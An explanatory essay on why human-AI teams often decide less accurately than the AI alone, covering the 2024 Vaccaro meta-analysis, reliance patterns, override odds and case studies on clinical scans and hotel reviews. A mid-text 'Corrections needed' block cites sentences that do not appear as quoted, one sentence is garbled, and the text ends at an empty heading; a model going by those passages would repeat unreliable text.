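# When human-AI teams decide worse than the AI alone

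## What it means for a team to do worse than its AI

On many tasks, a person who sees an AI's answer and makes the final decision does better than an unaided person but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this on average across 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found it again in an almost entirely separate set of newer studies, all on generative AI, which includes chatbots.

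The person on a human-AI team sees the AI's answer and could copy it every time, which would give the team exactly the AI's score. If the team scores lower, the person must have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. This happens mainly in decision tasks, where the person picks from a fixed set of options, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for a scan, or "genuine" or "fake" for a review.

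### Three scores, two comparisons

To detect the loss, a researcher has to measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does when no one changes its answers, and how well the team does. In the usual team, a person looks at the AI's output and makes the final decision.

H is the person's score, A is the AI's and T is the team's. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues call it *augmentation* when T is greater than H, and *synergy* when T is greater than both H and A. Other researchers, including Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call synergy "complementarity".

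Any team with synergy also has augmentation, but a team can have augmentation without synergy, and it can fall far short of the AI when the AI is much better than the person. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, a person is right on 65%, and the person tosses a coin to decide whose answer to use whenever they disagree. The team will get about 72.5% right, which is 7.5 points better than the person alone but 7.5 points worse than the AI alone. The team improves on the person only because it sometimes uses the AI's answer instead of the person's.

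A study that doesn't score the AI by itself would report this coin-tosser as a success, and most studies don't score it. *AutoAnalysis* gathered 1,955 effect sizes (each one a measured difference between people with AI and people without it), and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone. Across the whole collection, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53 of a standard deviation. Across the 171, teams fell 0.35 of a standard deviation short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. Experiments that score the AI may differ from the rest in other ways too, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, so we can't assume that the same shortfall applies to the other 1,784, and we don't know whether the person in those cases improved on the AI or made the result worse.

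### What can happen to a single case

Averages don't show how the loss comes about. For that one has to follow individual cases, and Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, offer a tidy way of doing it. They ask three yes-or-no questions about each case. Was the person's first judgment right, before the AI's answer came in? Was the AI's answer right? Was the final decision right? That gives eight possible "reliance patterns":

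| First judgment | AI's answer | Final decision | Reliance pattern | Simpler name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | wrong acceptance |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | right override |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | wrong override |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | (right answer kept) |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | wrong acceptance |
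| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | right override |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | wrong override |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | (right answer kept) |

The names in the fourth column can be confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" describes a person who was wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer, which most of us would call sensible. The names also conflict with usage elsewhere. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reserves "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

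Comparing the team with the AI requires fewer terms because the comparison depends only on whether the AI and the final decision were right, not on the person's first judgment. In a *right override*, the AI was wrong, the person rejected its answer, and the final decision was right. In a *wrong override*, the AI was right, the person rejected its answer, and the final decision was wrong. In a *wrong acceptance*, the AI was wrong and the person accepted its answer. In the two remaining rows, the AI and the final decision are both right, so the team does as well as the AI.

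(With more than two options there is one further possibility: the person rejects a wrong answer and picks a different wrong one. That leaves the team exactly where the AI was, so it changes nothing in what follows.)

The first judgment still matters for explaining why a case went wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment on reliance, notes that when the person and the AI already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have said the same thing anyway. The top row of the table is full of such cases. "Wrong acceptance" describes them fairly, but it doesn't show that the AI misled anyone.

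### Where the gap comes from

The team's accuracy is the share of cases in the four rows where the final decision is right. The AI's accuracy is the share in the four rows where its answer is right. Two rows belong to both groups, namely those where the AI and the final decision are both right, and they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. What survives is:

**team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides**

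This is bookkeeping and involves no psychology at all. It holds for any person, any AI and any task with right and wrong answers. (A rearranged version of it, paired with its counterpart for the person, is the condition for synergy that Campagner and colleagues prove.)

Wrong acceptances can't make a team do worse than its AI, because the AI alone would have made the same errors. Only wrong overrides can do that. Wrong acceptances still matter because every AI error is either corrected or missed, and each wrong acceptance is a correction the person failed to make.

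In an invented example, a person and an AI decide 100 cases with two options each. Alone, the AI is right on 80 and the person on 65. When they work as a team, the person overrides the AI 20 times. This corrects the answer in the 8 cases where the AI was wrong and introduces an error in the 12 where it was right. The team is therefore right on 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 cases, 4 fewer than the AI alone.

The team gets 11 more cases right than the person alone and 4 fewer than the AI alone. The person caught 8 of the AI's 20 errors but accepted the other 12, and also overruled the AI on 12 cases it had right. The same person therefore trusted the AI too much on some cases and too little on others. If they had caught five more errors, or left alone five of the right answers they spoiled, the team would have scored 81, one more than the AI.

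We can also work out the person's first judgments if we assume that their errors are independent of the AI's and that they never abandon an answon which the two agree. Both are then right on 52 cases and both wrong on 7. They disagree on the remaining 41, and the AI is right in 28 of those. The person keeps their own answer 20 times (8 right, 12 wrong) and switches to the AI's 21 times (16 right, 5 wrong). The 16 good switches minus the 5 bad ones give the 11 cases of augmentation. This person has some sense of when to hold firm and beats the coin-tosser's 72.5, but would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time.

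Real counts can look much like this. Campagner and colleagues went through seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. In one of them radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans; in another, medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Both used a simulated AI. Adding up the published counts gives:

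| | Invented example | Knee MRI | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 1,548 | 840 |
| Person alone | 65% | 76% | 59% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Team | 76% | 77% | 66% |
| Right overrides | 8 | 203 | 72 |
| Wrong overrides | 12 | 249 | 102 |
| Wrong acceptances | 12 | 103 | 180 |

The two teams fall short of their AI by similar amounts, three or four percentage points, but the radiologists corrected a smaller share of their mistakes than the ECG readers did. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, the radiologists switched on only 46 of 284 decisions (16%), while the ECG readers switched on 71 of 173 (41%). Both groups had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them slower to change it, so I wouldn't read these rates as typical of every way of showing people an AI's answer.

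The ECG column also shows how little a count of wrong acceptances reveals by itself. In 168 of the 180, the reader had been wrong before the AI's answer appeared. Only 12 times did a reader give up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. (The loss is no law of nature, either: in three of the seven studies the team beat both the clinicians and the AI.)

### Giving the AI too much weight, or too little

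*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study of radiologists, defines two errors in how people weigh an AI's information against their own. *Automation bias* is giving the AI's information too much weight, and *automation neglect* is giving it too little.

Wrong acceptances are only a loose sign of bias, and wrong overrides only a loose sign of neglect. Even someone who weighed everything correctly would make some errors of both kinds, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. The person in the invented example kept their own answer in 20 of 41 disagreements, roughly as if they and the AI were equally good, although the AI was right in 28. That looks like neglect. Yet the same person gave up a right answer for a wrong one five times, which a common measure of automation bias would count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),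 a pathology study, describes that measure as the rate at which wrong system output displaces a right first judgment.

Researchers have found both tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, reports automation neglect: participants relied on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. When a team does worse than its AI, neglect seems the more likely cause, because a team can only fall below the AI's accuracy by rejecting some of its correct answers.

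### Why keep the person anyway

The team in the example would get four more of its 100 cases right if it handed them all to the AI, but accuracy isn't all that matters, and there are decent reasons not to hand them over.

Sometimes the law or a regulator determines which comparison matters. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than operate on their own. Where full automation isn't allowed, the AI's solo score is still a useful benchmark, but using the AI alone isn't an option, so the practical test is augmentation. A patient or a defendant may also need a person who is accountable for the decision.

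The score may also leave out things people care about. Accuracy counts every mistake the same. Suppose the 8 errors the person caught were missed cancers and the 12 they introduced were false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as five false alarms would conclude that the person prevented 40 units of harm and caused 12, and would prefer the team that scored 76. But someone has to check that the overrides follow this pattern, because the same calculation could just as easily favor the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues add that relative accuracy misses fairness, legal compliance and patient trust. It also misses the time and effort the interaction takes, which counts against keeping the person.

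A radiologist usually has information that the AI lacks, such as why the treating doctor ordered the scan, and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which privacy rules and logistics make hard to collect for training an AI. This information ought to raise the team's score, so it is a poor explanation for a low one. An experiment that shows people only what the AI has seen may make the team look worse than it would in a clinic. If people do have the extra information and the team still does worse than the AI, they have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

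---

**Corrections needed in the text above:** three sentences slipped through in a faulty form.

- "That surprised me-too worriers about 'rubber-stamping' might expect them to be the main culprit, but a wrong acceptance is…" should read: "Anyone who worries about people rubber-stamping an AI's answers might expect them to be the main culprit, but a wrong acceptance is…"
- "so I wouldn't read these rates as typical…" should read: "so these rates may not be typical…"
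- "For those, we just don't know whether…" should read: "For those, nobody knows whether…"

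## The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments in which people worked with an AI, and included only those that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They registered their rules in advance and limited the search to work from January 2020 to June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they screened, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments. Many of the experiments tested several versions of the AI or the task, so together they produced 370 effect sizes. When a paper showed its results only in a chart, they asked its authors for the numbers, and if nobody answered, they used software to read the values off the chart.

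### One scale for 106 experiments

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the number of images labeled correctly, the error in a predicted house price, or the rated quality of a written summary. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference into *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far one person's score typically lies from the average), with a slight correction for small samples.

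Suppose 30 people working alone average 65% and another 30 working with an AI average 71%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. The six-point difference is 0.6 of a standard deviation, which the correction reduces to a g of 0.59. With only five people in each group, g would be 0.54. Researchers conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A given g doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same six-point difference would give a g of about 1.2.

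Effect sizes from the same experiment can also rely on shared data. An experiment that compares four versions of an AI tool with a single group of unaided people yields four effect sizes, and if that group happened to perform poorly, all four versions will look good. Counting the results as four separate pieces of evidence would overstate the strength of the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance variation in who took part, differences between conditions within an experiment, and differences between experiments.

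### Worse than the better partner

Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that the result was "our most surprising finding", because many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. These are the pooled estimates:

| Team compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the person and the AI (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
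| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to +0.62 |

It would be easy to read the first row as proof that teams do worse than their AI, but the third row doesn't support that. Over all 370 comparisons, teams scored somewhat higher than the AI alone, with an interval that just includes zero. The AI was the weaker partner in about a third of the comparisons, and there the team beat it by a wide margin. Splitting the comparisons by who did better alone gives a much clearer result:

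| Team compared with | AI better alone (249 effect sizes) | Person better alone (121 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.46 (+0.28 to +0.65) |
| The person alone | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | −0.53 | +2.20 |

The −0.54 result is the one that matters for anyone who already has a good AI. When the AI was better than the person, the two together performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. Adding a weaker AI helped when the person was better.

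(Where the person is the better partner, the first two rows describe the same comparison and ought to agree. They differ a little because each comes from a model fitted to all 370 effect sizes. A model fitted to the 121 alone gives +0.39 for both.)

The left-hand column also gives a rough check on how well people chose when the AI was stronger. Their teams were 0.74 above the person alone and about 0.54 below the AI alone, a little under 60% of the way from one to the other. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would put a team halfway, so on average people did slightly better than chance. In the right-hand column they did far better than chance, because the teams beat the better partner, which is impossible by tossing a coin.

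### Why the stronger partner matters so much

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it. They cite an experiment in which people worked with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks. Together they did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than it at identifying birds in photographs.

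Part of the pattern would appear even if people's judgment stayed the same, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils a tenth of its right answers. With an AI that is right in 60 cases out of 100, that person fixes 20 and spoils 6, for a gain of 14. With an AI that is right in 95, they fix 2.5 and spoil 9.5, for a loss of 7. The gain turns into a loss when the AI's accuracy passes about 83%.

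### Decisions and creations

Vaccaro and colleagues compared decision tasks, including numerical estimates, with creation tasks, in which participants produced something open-ended, such as a text. The 336 effect sizes from decision tasks averaged −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). The 34 from creation tasks averaged +0.19, but the interval (−0.09 to +0.48) includes zero, so they don't establish that teams outperform the better partner alone. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

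Their explanation is that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts. A person can supply the idea for an image or a document, and the AI can fill in the background or the boilerplate. In most of the decision experiments, the work wasn't divided this way. The person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

That may be right, but the supplement to the meta-analysis contains figures that suggest a duller reason. For each type of output, it gives the team's lead over the person and the team's lead over the AI. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough idea of how far the AI was ahead of the person to begin with:

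| What the task asked for | Effect sizes | AI's lead over the person (rough) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 24 | +1.7 | −0.81 |
| One of two options | 132 | +0.7 | −0.53 |
| One of several options | 180 | −0.2 | +0.11 |
| Open-ended content | 34 | −0.5 | +0.19 |

The further ahead the AI was, the worse the team did relative to the better partner. AI was weakest on creation tasks, as expected for experiments published before mid-2023. The subtraction is only approximate because each experiment has its own standard deviation. Decisions with several options also show no average loss, so the −0.27 for decision tasks comes from yes-or-no judgments and numerical estimates.

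Vaccaro and colleagues ran a separate regression for each feature of the experiments, so their results can't show whether open-ended work itself helps or whether people were better than the AI at it. The later pool of studies on generative AI leaves the same doubt, because in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the AI clearly beat people on decision tasks, while the two performed more alike on creation tasks. The +0.19 may therefore not hold for someone using a current model to write reports.

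### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Researchers have put a good deal of work into showing people why an AI gave its answer, or how sure it was, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 pool. Teams that saw an explanation fell 0.25 short of the better partner, and teams without one fell 0.21 short. The shortfall was 0.12 with a confidence score and 0.29 without one, a difference that chance could produce. The type of participant didn't matter much either. Teams with experts and teams with non-experts both fell 0.23 short, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) did slightly, but not significantly, worse than everyone else. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less effort into explanations and confidence scores and more into how the work is organised.

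Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think it is too early to give up on explanations. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one put people through a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Those conditions give people little chance to learn when the AI is unreliable. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

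Those conditions looked better. With feedback, teams came out 0.12 above the better partner, and without it 0.17 below, though both estimates are compatible with zero. The contrast was sharper where participants also saw explanations:

| Conditions with AI explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

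The idea is plausible because an explanation helps a person judge the AI's answer only once they have learned which explanations went with wrong answers. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues also found that participants moved toward the better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals.

The evidence is still thin because there are only 24 effect sizes, their interval includes zero, and none of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback. The studies that offered feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other features in turn. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if feedback works in the laboratory, it would be harder to provide in a hospital or a court, where the right answer may not be known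 for months, if ever.

### Assigning parts of the task in advance

Division of labour was the other feature without a significant effect, but only three of the 106 experiments tested it by giving the person and the AI separate parts of the job from the start. Their four effect sizes average +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which includes anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

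The three experiments' individual results are more informative than their average. In Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI had used to analyze a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The AI made the final decision, which is usually the person's role. In Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI passed some images to a person, and the team again did better than either partner alone. In Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, well above the AI's unedited drafts (4.7) but below the summaries people wrote themselves (5.8).

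In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had more such experiments and found that some division of labour was associated with better results, relative both to the person alone and to the better partner alone (p = 0.031 for the latter). They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from others in many other ways.

### Does luck in the baseline exaggerate the loss?

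The synergy estimate is biased slightly against the team. For each comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues measured the team against either the person or the AI, whichever had the higher average score. Any average from a limited sample is partly luck, and the higher of two such averages is more likely to have been raised by luck, so this baseline is slightly too high. Neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor the referees whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* discuss this bias.

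Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, and each average has the sampling error of a group of 50, which is 1/√50, or about 0.14 of a standard deviation. The higher of two such independent averages overshoots the truth by 0.56 times that error, or about 0.08 of a standard deviation. The overshoot is largest when the partners are equally good. If the AI is really half a standard deviation better, chance almost never changes which average is higher, and the overshoot falls below 0.001.

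Luck of this kind could produce the whole −0.23 only if the person and the AI were equally good in every experiment and each average came from about six people, which isn't believable for this set of experiments. Correcting every experiment by 0.08, which is too much, would leave a loss of 0.15 with an interval that just reaches zero. The −0.54 for cases where the AI was stronger is far too large a loss for such luck to explain.

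Luck also affects which cases people saw. Some of the experiments used 500 images and others as few as 15, and an AI could easily score better on 15 images than it would on a larger set. A team that sees the AI's answers to those images also benefits somewhat, so it is hard to say how much this adds to the measured loss. Overall, the true average loss is probably somewhat smaller than 0.23.

Other checks barely change the estimate. Leaving out any single effect size, experiment or paper keeps it between −0.28 and −0.19, and dropping 11 outliers gives −0.25. Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor certain results. They found no sign of it for synergy but some for augmentation, where the less precise experiments tended to report larger gains. They did not correct for it, on the grounds that correction methods can overcorrect.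 The +0.64 estimate of how much an AI helps people is therefore probably too high.

### An average over very different experiments

The average loss of 0.23 is a poor predictor of any particular team's result. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7% for synergy, which means that nearly all the variation among the effect sizes reflects real differences rather than sampling error. About three quarters of the total variation is between experiments, and most of the rest is between conditions of the same experiment.

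The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are above zero. The interval of −0.39 to −0.07 measures the uncertainty in the average effect, so a hospital about to introduce an AI can't use it to predict its own result.

Simple counts are consistent with this. Of the 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat the better partner in 140 (44%). It beat the AI alone in 165 (52%).

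The average of −0.23 also depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. The AI was the better partner in 67% of the comparisons. If that share had been 46%, the average would have been about zero, given the estimates of −0.54 when the AI was better and +0.46 when the human was. In the peer-review file, a referee commenting on an early draft said that studies tend to focus on tasks that AI can do well, and that teams will rarely beat the better partner as AI improves. Neither the referee nor Vaccaro and colleagues see this as the end of human-AI collaboration. But the −0.54 is the better guide to a world in which AI is the stronger partner on more and more tasks.

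### After language models

The literature search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the pooled experiments mostly used simple classifiers, and that the effect sizes may not describe work with current systems. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the AI was simulated.

The older results held some hints that the loss might fade. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average of −0.59 with simpler machine-learning models and −0.02 with deep learning, the family of methods behind modern AI. By year of publication, the averages ran as follows:

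| Year | Synergy |
|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 |
| 2021 | −0.47 |
| 2022 | +0.01 |
| 2023 | +0.11 |

They described this as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing experiments with synergy in mind.

The newer studies don't continue the trend. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. That interval overlaps a good deal with the 2024 estimate, so the result doesn't show that the loss has grown. But it does make it hard to argue that the loss was limited to old-fashioned classifiers and went away once people could talk to the AI.

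The new figure's reliability depends partly on the AI agents that did nearly all the work, from searching 15,495 records to reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked further samples. The authors describe their own checks as small and point out that models from different families can make similar mistakes. They included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, the newest AI systems are probably missing. Contrary to the 2024 analysis, teams whose AI gave explanations gained more over the person alone (p = 0.002), though this result concerns only augmentation.

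### What a synergy score leaves out

The meta-analysis began as a much smaller paper, with 25 studies and an experiment on writing web pages with GPT-3. A referee of that version objected to comparing average performance, because hospitals and courts keep people involved for fear of rare but serious errors, which averages don't capture. According to the peer-review file in Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers agreed that this was important and added a call for measures that weigh errors by how serious they are. They didn't recalculate the pooled estimate, which still relies on whatever each experiment measured.

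Ferrario and colleagues go further and argue that synergy shouldn't serve as a stand-alone standard. Because it is relative, two poor partners can achieve it. A person who is right on 40% of cases and an AI that is right on 45% would show synergy if they reached 50% together, which is still too inaccurate to rely on for decisions. Synergy is also impossible with a perfect AI, even though a person who accepted all its answers would never be wrong. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients or defendants.

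Another limit is that someone has to know the right answers before computing the score, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on her current patient. A score from past cases may also stop holding when the developer updates the AI or the doctor's habits change. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a team's way of working is reliable, alongside its training, its monitoring and tests under realistic conditions. They advise regulators against requiring synergy.

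They also want researchers to report the time or other resources that a gain requires. Their formula multiplies the resources used in the interaction by a rate that the institution sets, then subtracts the result from the reduction in error. Suppose a team lowers the error rate from the AI's 20% to 18% but needs four extra minutes per case. A hospital that expects an improvement of at least one percentage point for each minute of a doctor's time gets 2 − 4 = −2 and should not use the team. A hospital that would accept a quarter of a point per minute gets 2 − 1 = +1 and should use it. In both cases, the team has synergy by the definition that Vaccaro and colleagues used.

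## Hotel reviews and bird photographs: when overriding the AI pays

Teams in the meta-analysis fell short of their stronger partner mostly when that partner was the AI, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, held most of those things constant and varied the task. They used one interface, one pool of online workers and an AI that was equally accurate on fake hotel reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. Teams did worse than the AI on the reviews but better on the birds.

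### One interface, three tasks

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $2 for about 15 minutes' work. Each person labeled 30 items from one task. A third worked without an AI. Another third read that the AI was 90% accurate, then saw its answer to every item. The rest got the same information, and on 10 items they also saw a *behavior description*, a sentence stating how accurate the AI was on items of that kind. The researchers removed 16 people who failed an attention check or scored under 10%, which left about 23 for each combination of task and condition.

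The AI was a mock-up whose mistakes the researchers had set in advance. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, 2 of 5 items of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another. Its overall score was 22 out of 30, or 73%, well below the advertised 90%, because a test with a true 90% and two clusters of errors would have taken too long. The difficult hotel reviews were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The difficult bird photographs showed two species of wren and two of woodpecker.

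| | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per item | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Person alone | 55% | about 90% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | no significant change from the person alone | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues quote the team scores of 69% and 90% in their meta-analysis but don't say which condition they come from. The numbers fit the people who saw behavior descriptions. The 95% intervals for those people's gains over unaided people were 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds, and the quoted gains of 14 and 9 points fall near the middle of each. The bird result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

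So showing people the AI's answers probably wasn't enough to produce the 90% for birds. People who saw the answers without descriptions did better than unaided people on the ordinary birds but worse on the woodpeckers, where they accepted wrong labels. Over all 30 birds, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that an overall score can hide a change like this. If an AI makes people more accurate where it is right and less accurate where it is wrong, their average may stay the same while they become worse at catching its errors.

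The three tasks partly support Vaccaro and colleagues' idea that people who outperform the AI also know better when to trust it. People who scored 55% alone did no better on the difficult reviews when a description warned them about the AI. People who scored 81% alone could fix the woodpecker labels, but only after the warning, so outperforming the AI isn't enough by itself. On the satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, and Cabrera and colleagues think these people noticed and corrected the AI's clusters of errors without prompting.

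### How strong the evidence against the AI has to be

With two options, overriding the AI helps only if the AI is more likely wrong than right about that item. Before the person reads a review, the odds that the AI is wrong about it are (1 − *a*) to *a*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. For an AI with 73% accuracy, the odds are 27 to 73.

Reading the review changes those odds. Suppose the person notices something that counts against the AI's answer. Its *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often they would notice such a thing when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The new odds come from multiplying:

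**odds that the AI is wrong = (1 − a)/a × likelihood ratio**

The odds exceed one, and the override pays, when the likelihood ratio is above a/(1 − a).

| AI's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed to override |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

The step from 90% to 95% looks small, but it halves the AI's errors and so roughly doubles the evidence a person needs. There is also a way to apply the rule without any odds. Imagine that the person had never seen the AI's answer and had started out thinking that "fake" and "genuine" were equally likely. To justify overriding a 95% accurate AI, the review alone would have to make them more than 95% sure. (This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, which often isn't true.)

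People working alone judged hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, so their typical judgment had a likelihood ratio of about 55/45, or 1.2. That is much too weak to justify overriding any of these AIs. Some of their judgments must have been stronger, and a person who could tell which ones might still have improved on the AI.

The right value of *a* is the AI's accuracy on the kind of item being judged, which varied widely in this experiment. Someone who believed the advertised 90% would have required a likelihood ratio of 9 to override the AI on any review. They actually needed 19 for ordinary reviews, 0.67 for short ones and 0.25 for those with many exclamation marks. When the required ratio is below one, the person should reject the AI's answer even with no evidence of their own. For the reviews with many exclamation marks, they should reject it unless their own evidence favors it by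 more than four to one.

So people with behavior descriptions could have scored well without reading a single review. Accepting the AI's answer on the ordinary reviews would have given them 19 right out of 20, and choosing the opposite on the other two kinds would have given them 3 out of 5 and 4 out of 5. That is 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with the 69% that the actual teams scored. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But with only two options, doubting one answer ought to mean choosing the other.

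The descriptions also helped in a way the researchers hadn't expected, because people who saw them relied more on the AI for the ordinary reviews, which had no description. This was sensible by the likelihood-ratio rule, since knowing that the errors cluster in short and excitable reviews is a reason to trust the AI more on the rest. People in this group also improved with practice. In an exploratory analysis, their accuracy rose by about 0.6 of a percentage point per review, or some 18 points over the whole session, so the 69% average includes lower accuracy early on.

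With ten options, if the AI labels a bird as a wren and it probably isn't one, nine other answers remain. An override therefore helps only when the person's own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. The choice was easier with the woodpeckers because the AI confused two species with each other, so a person who learned of the confusion had one obvious alternative.

### The same reviewer with a better AI

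When the AI improves and the person keeps working the same way, the likelihood-ratio rule shows which of their overrides stop improving accuracy first. An invented reviewer, for example, looks for two signs that the AI has made a mistake. The strong sign is a factual slip, such as praise for a rooftop pool that the hotel doesn't have, in a review that the AI called genuine. She finds a sign this strong in 12% of the reviews the AI gets wrong and 1% of those it gets right, a likelihood ratio of 12. The weak sign is a tone that doesn't fit the AI's answer. She finds only the weak sign in 30% of the reviews the AI gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, a ratio of 3.

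She overrides the AI whenever she finds either sign. Over 1,000 reviews, her right overrides minus her wrong ones come to:

| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Weak sign | Strong sign | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 81 − 73 = +8 | 32 − 7 = +25 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 30 − 90 = −60 | 12 − 9 = +3 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 15 − 95 = −80 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 87% |

She should act on either sign with the weakest AI, only on the strong sign with the 90% AI, and on neither with the 95% AI. She might never learn this from her own results, because the team's accuracy rises from 76% to 84% to 87% as the AI improves. Only a comparison with the AI alone would show that she raises accuracy by three points with the weakest AI and lowers it by eight with the 95% AI.

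*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. A person who combined all the evidence perfectly would never do worse by seeing an AI's recommendation, since they could ignore it. Real people combine evidence imperfectly, and the model subtracts a penalty for this from the value of the AI's information. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the assisted person.

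Before that point, the effect of assistance depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, the assisted person beats both the unaided person and the AI over some range of AI quality. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and the assisted person does best only once the AI is good enough. When it is large, assistance is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. These results depend on people mistakenly counting shared evidence twice, so someone who learned to avoid that mistake could remain worth including in the decision for longer.

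### Seven clinical studies

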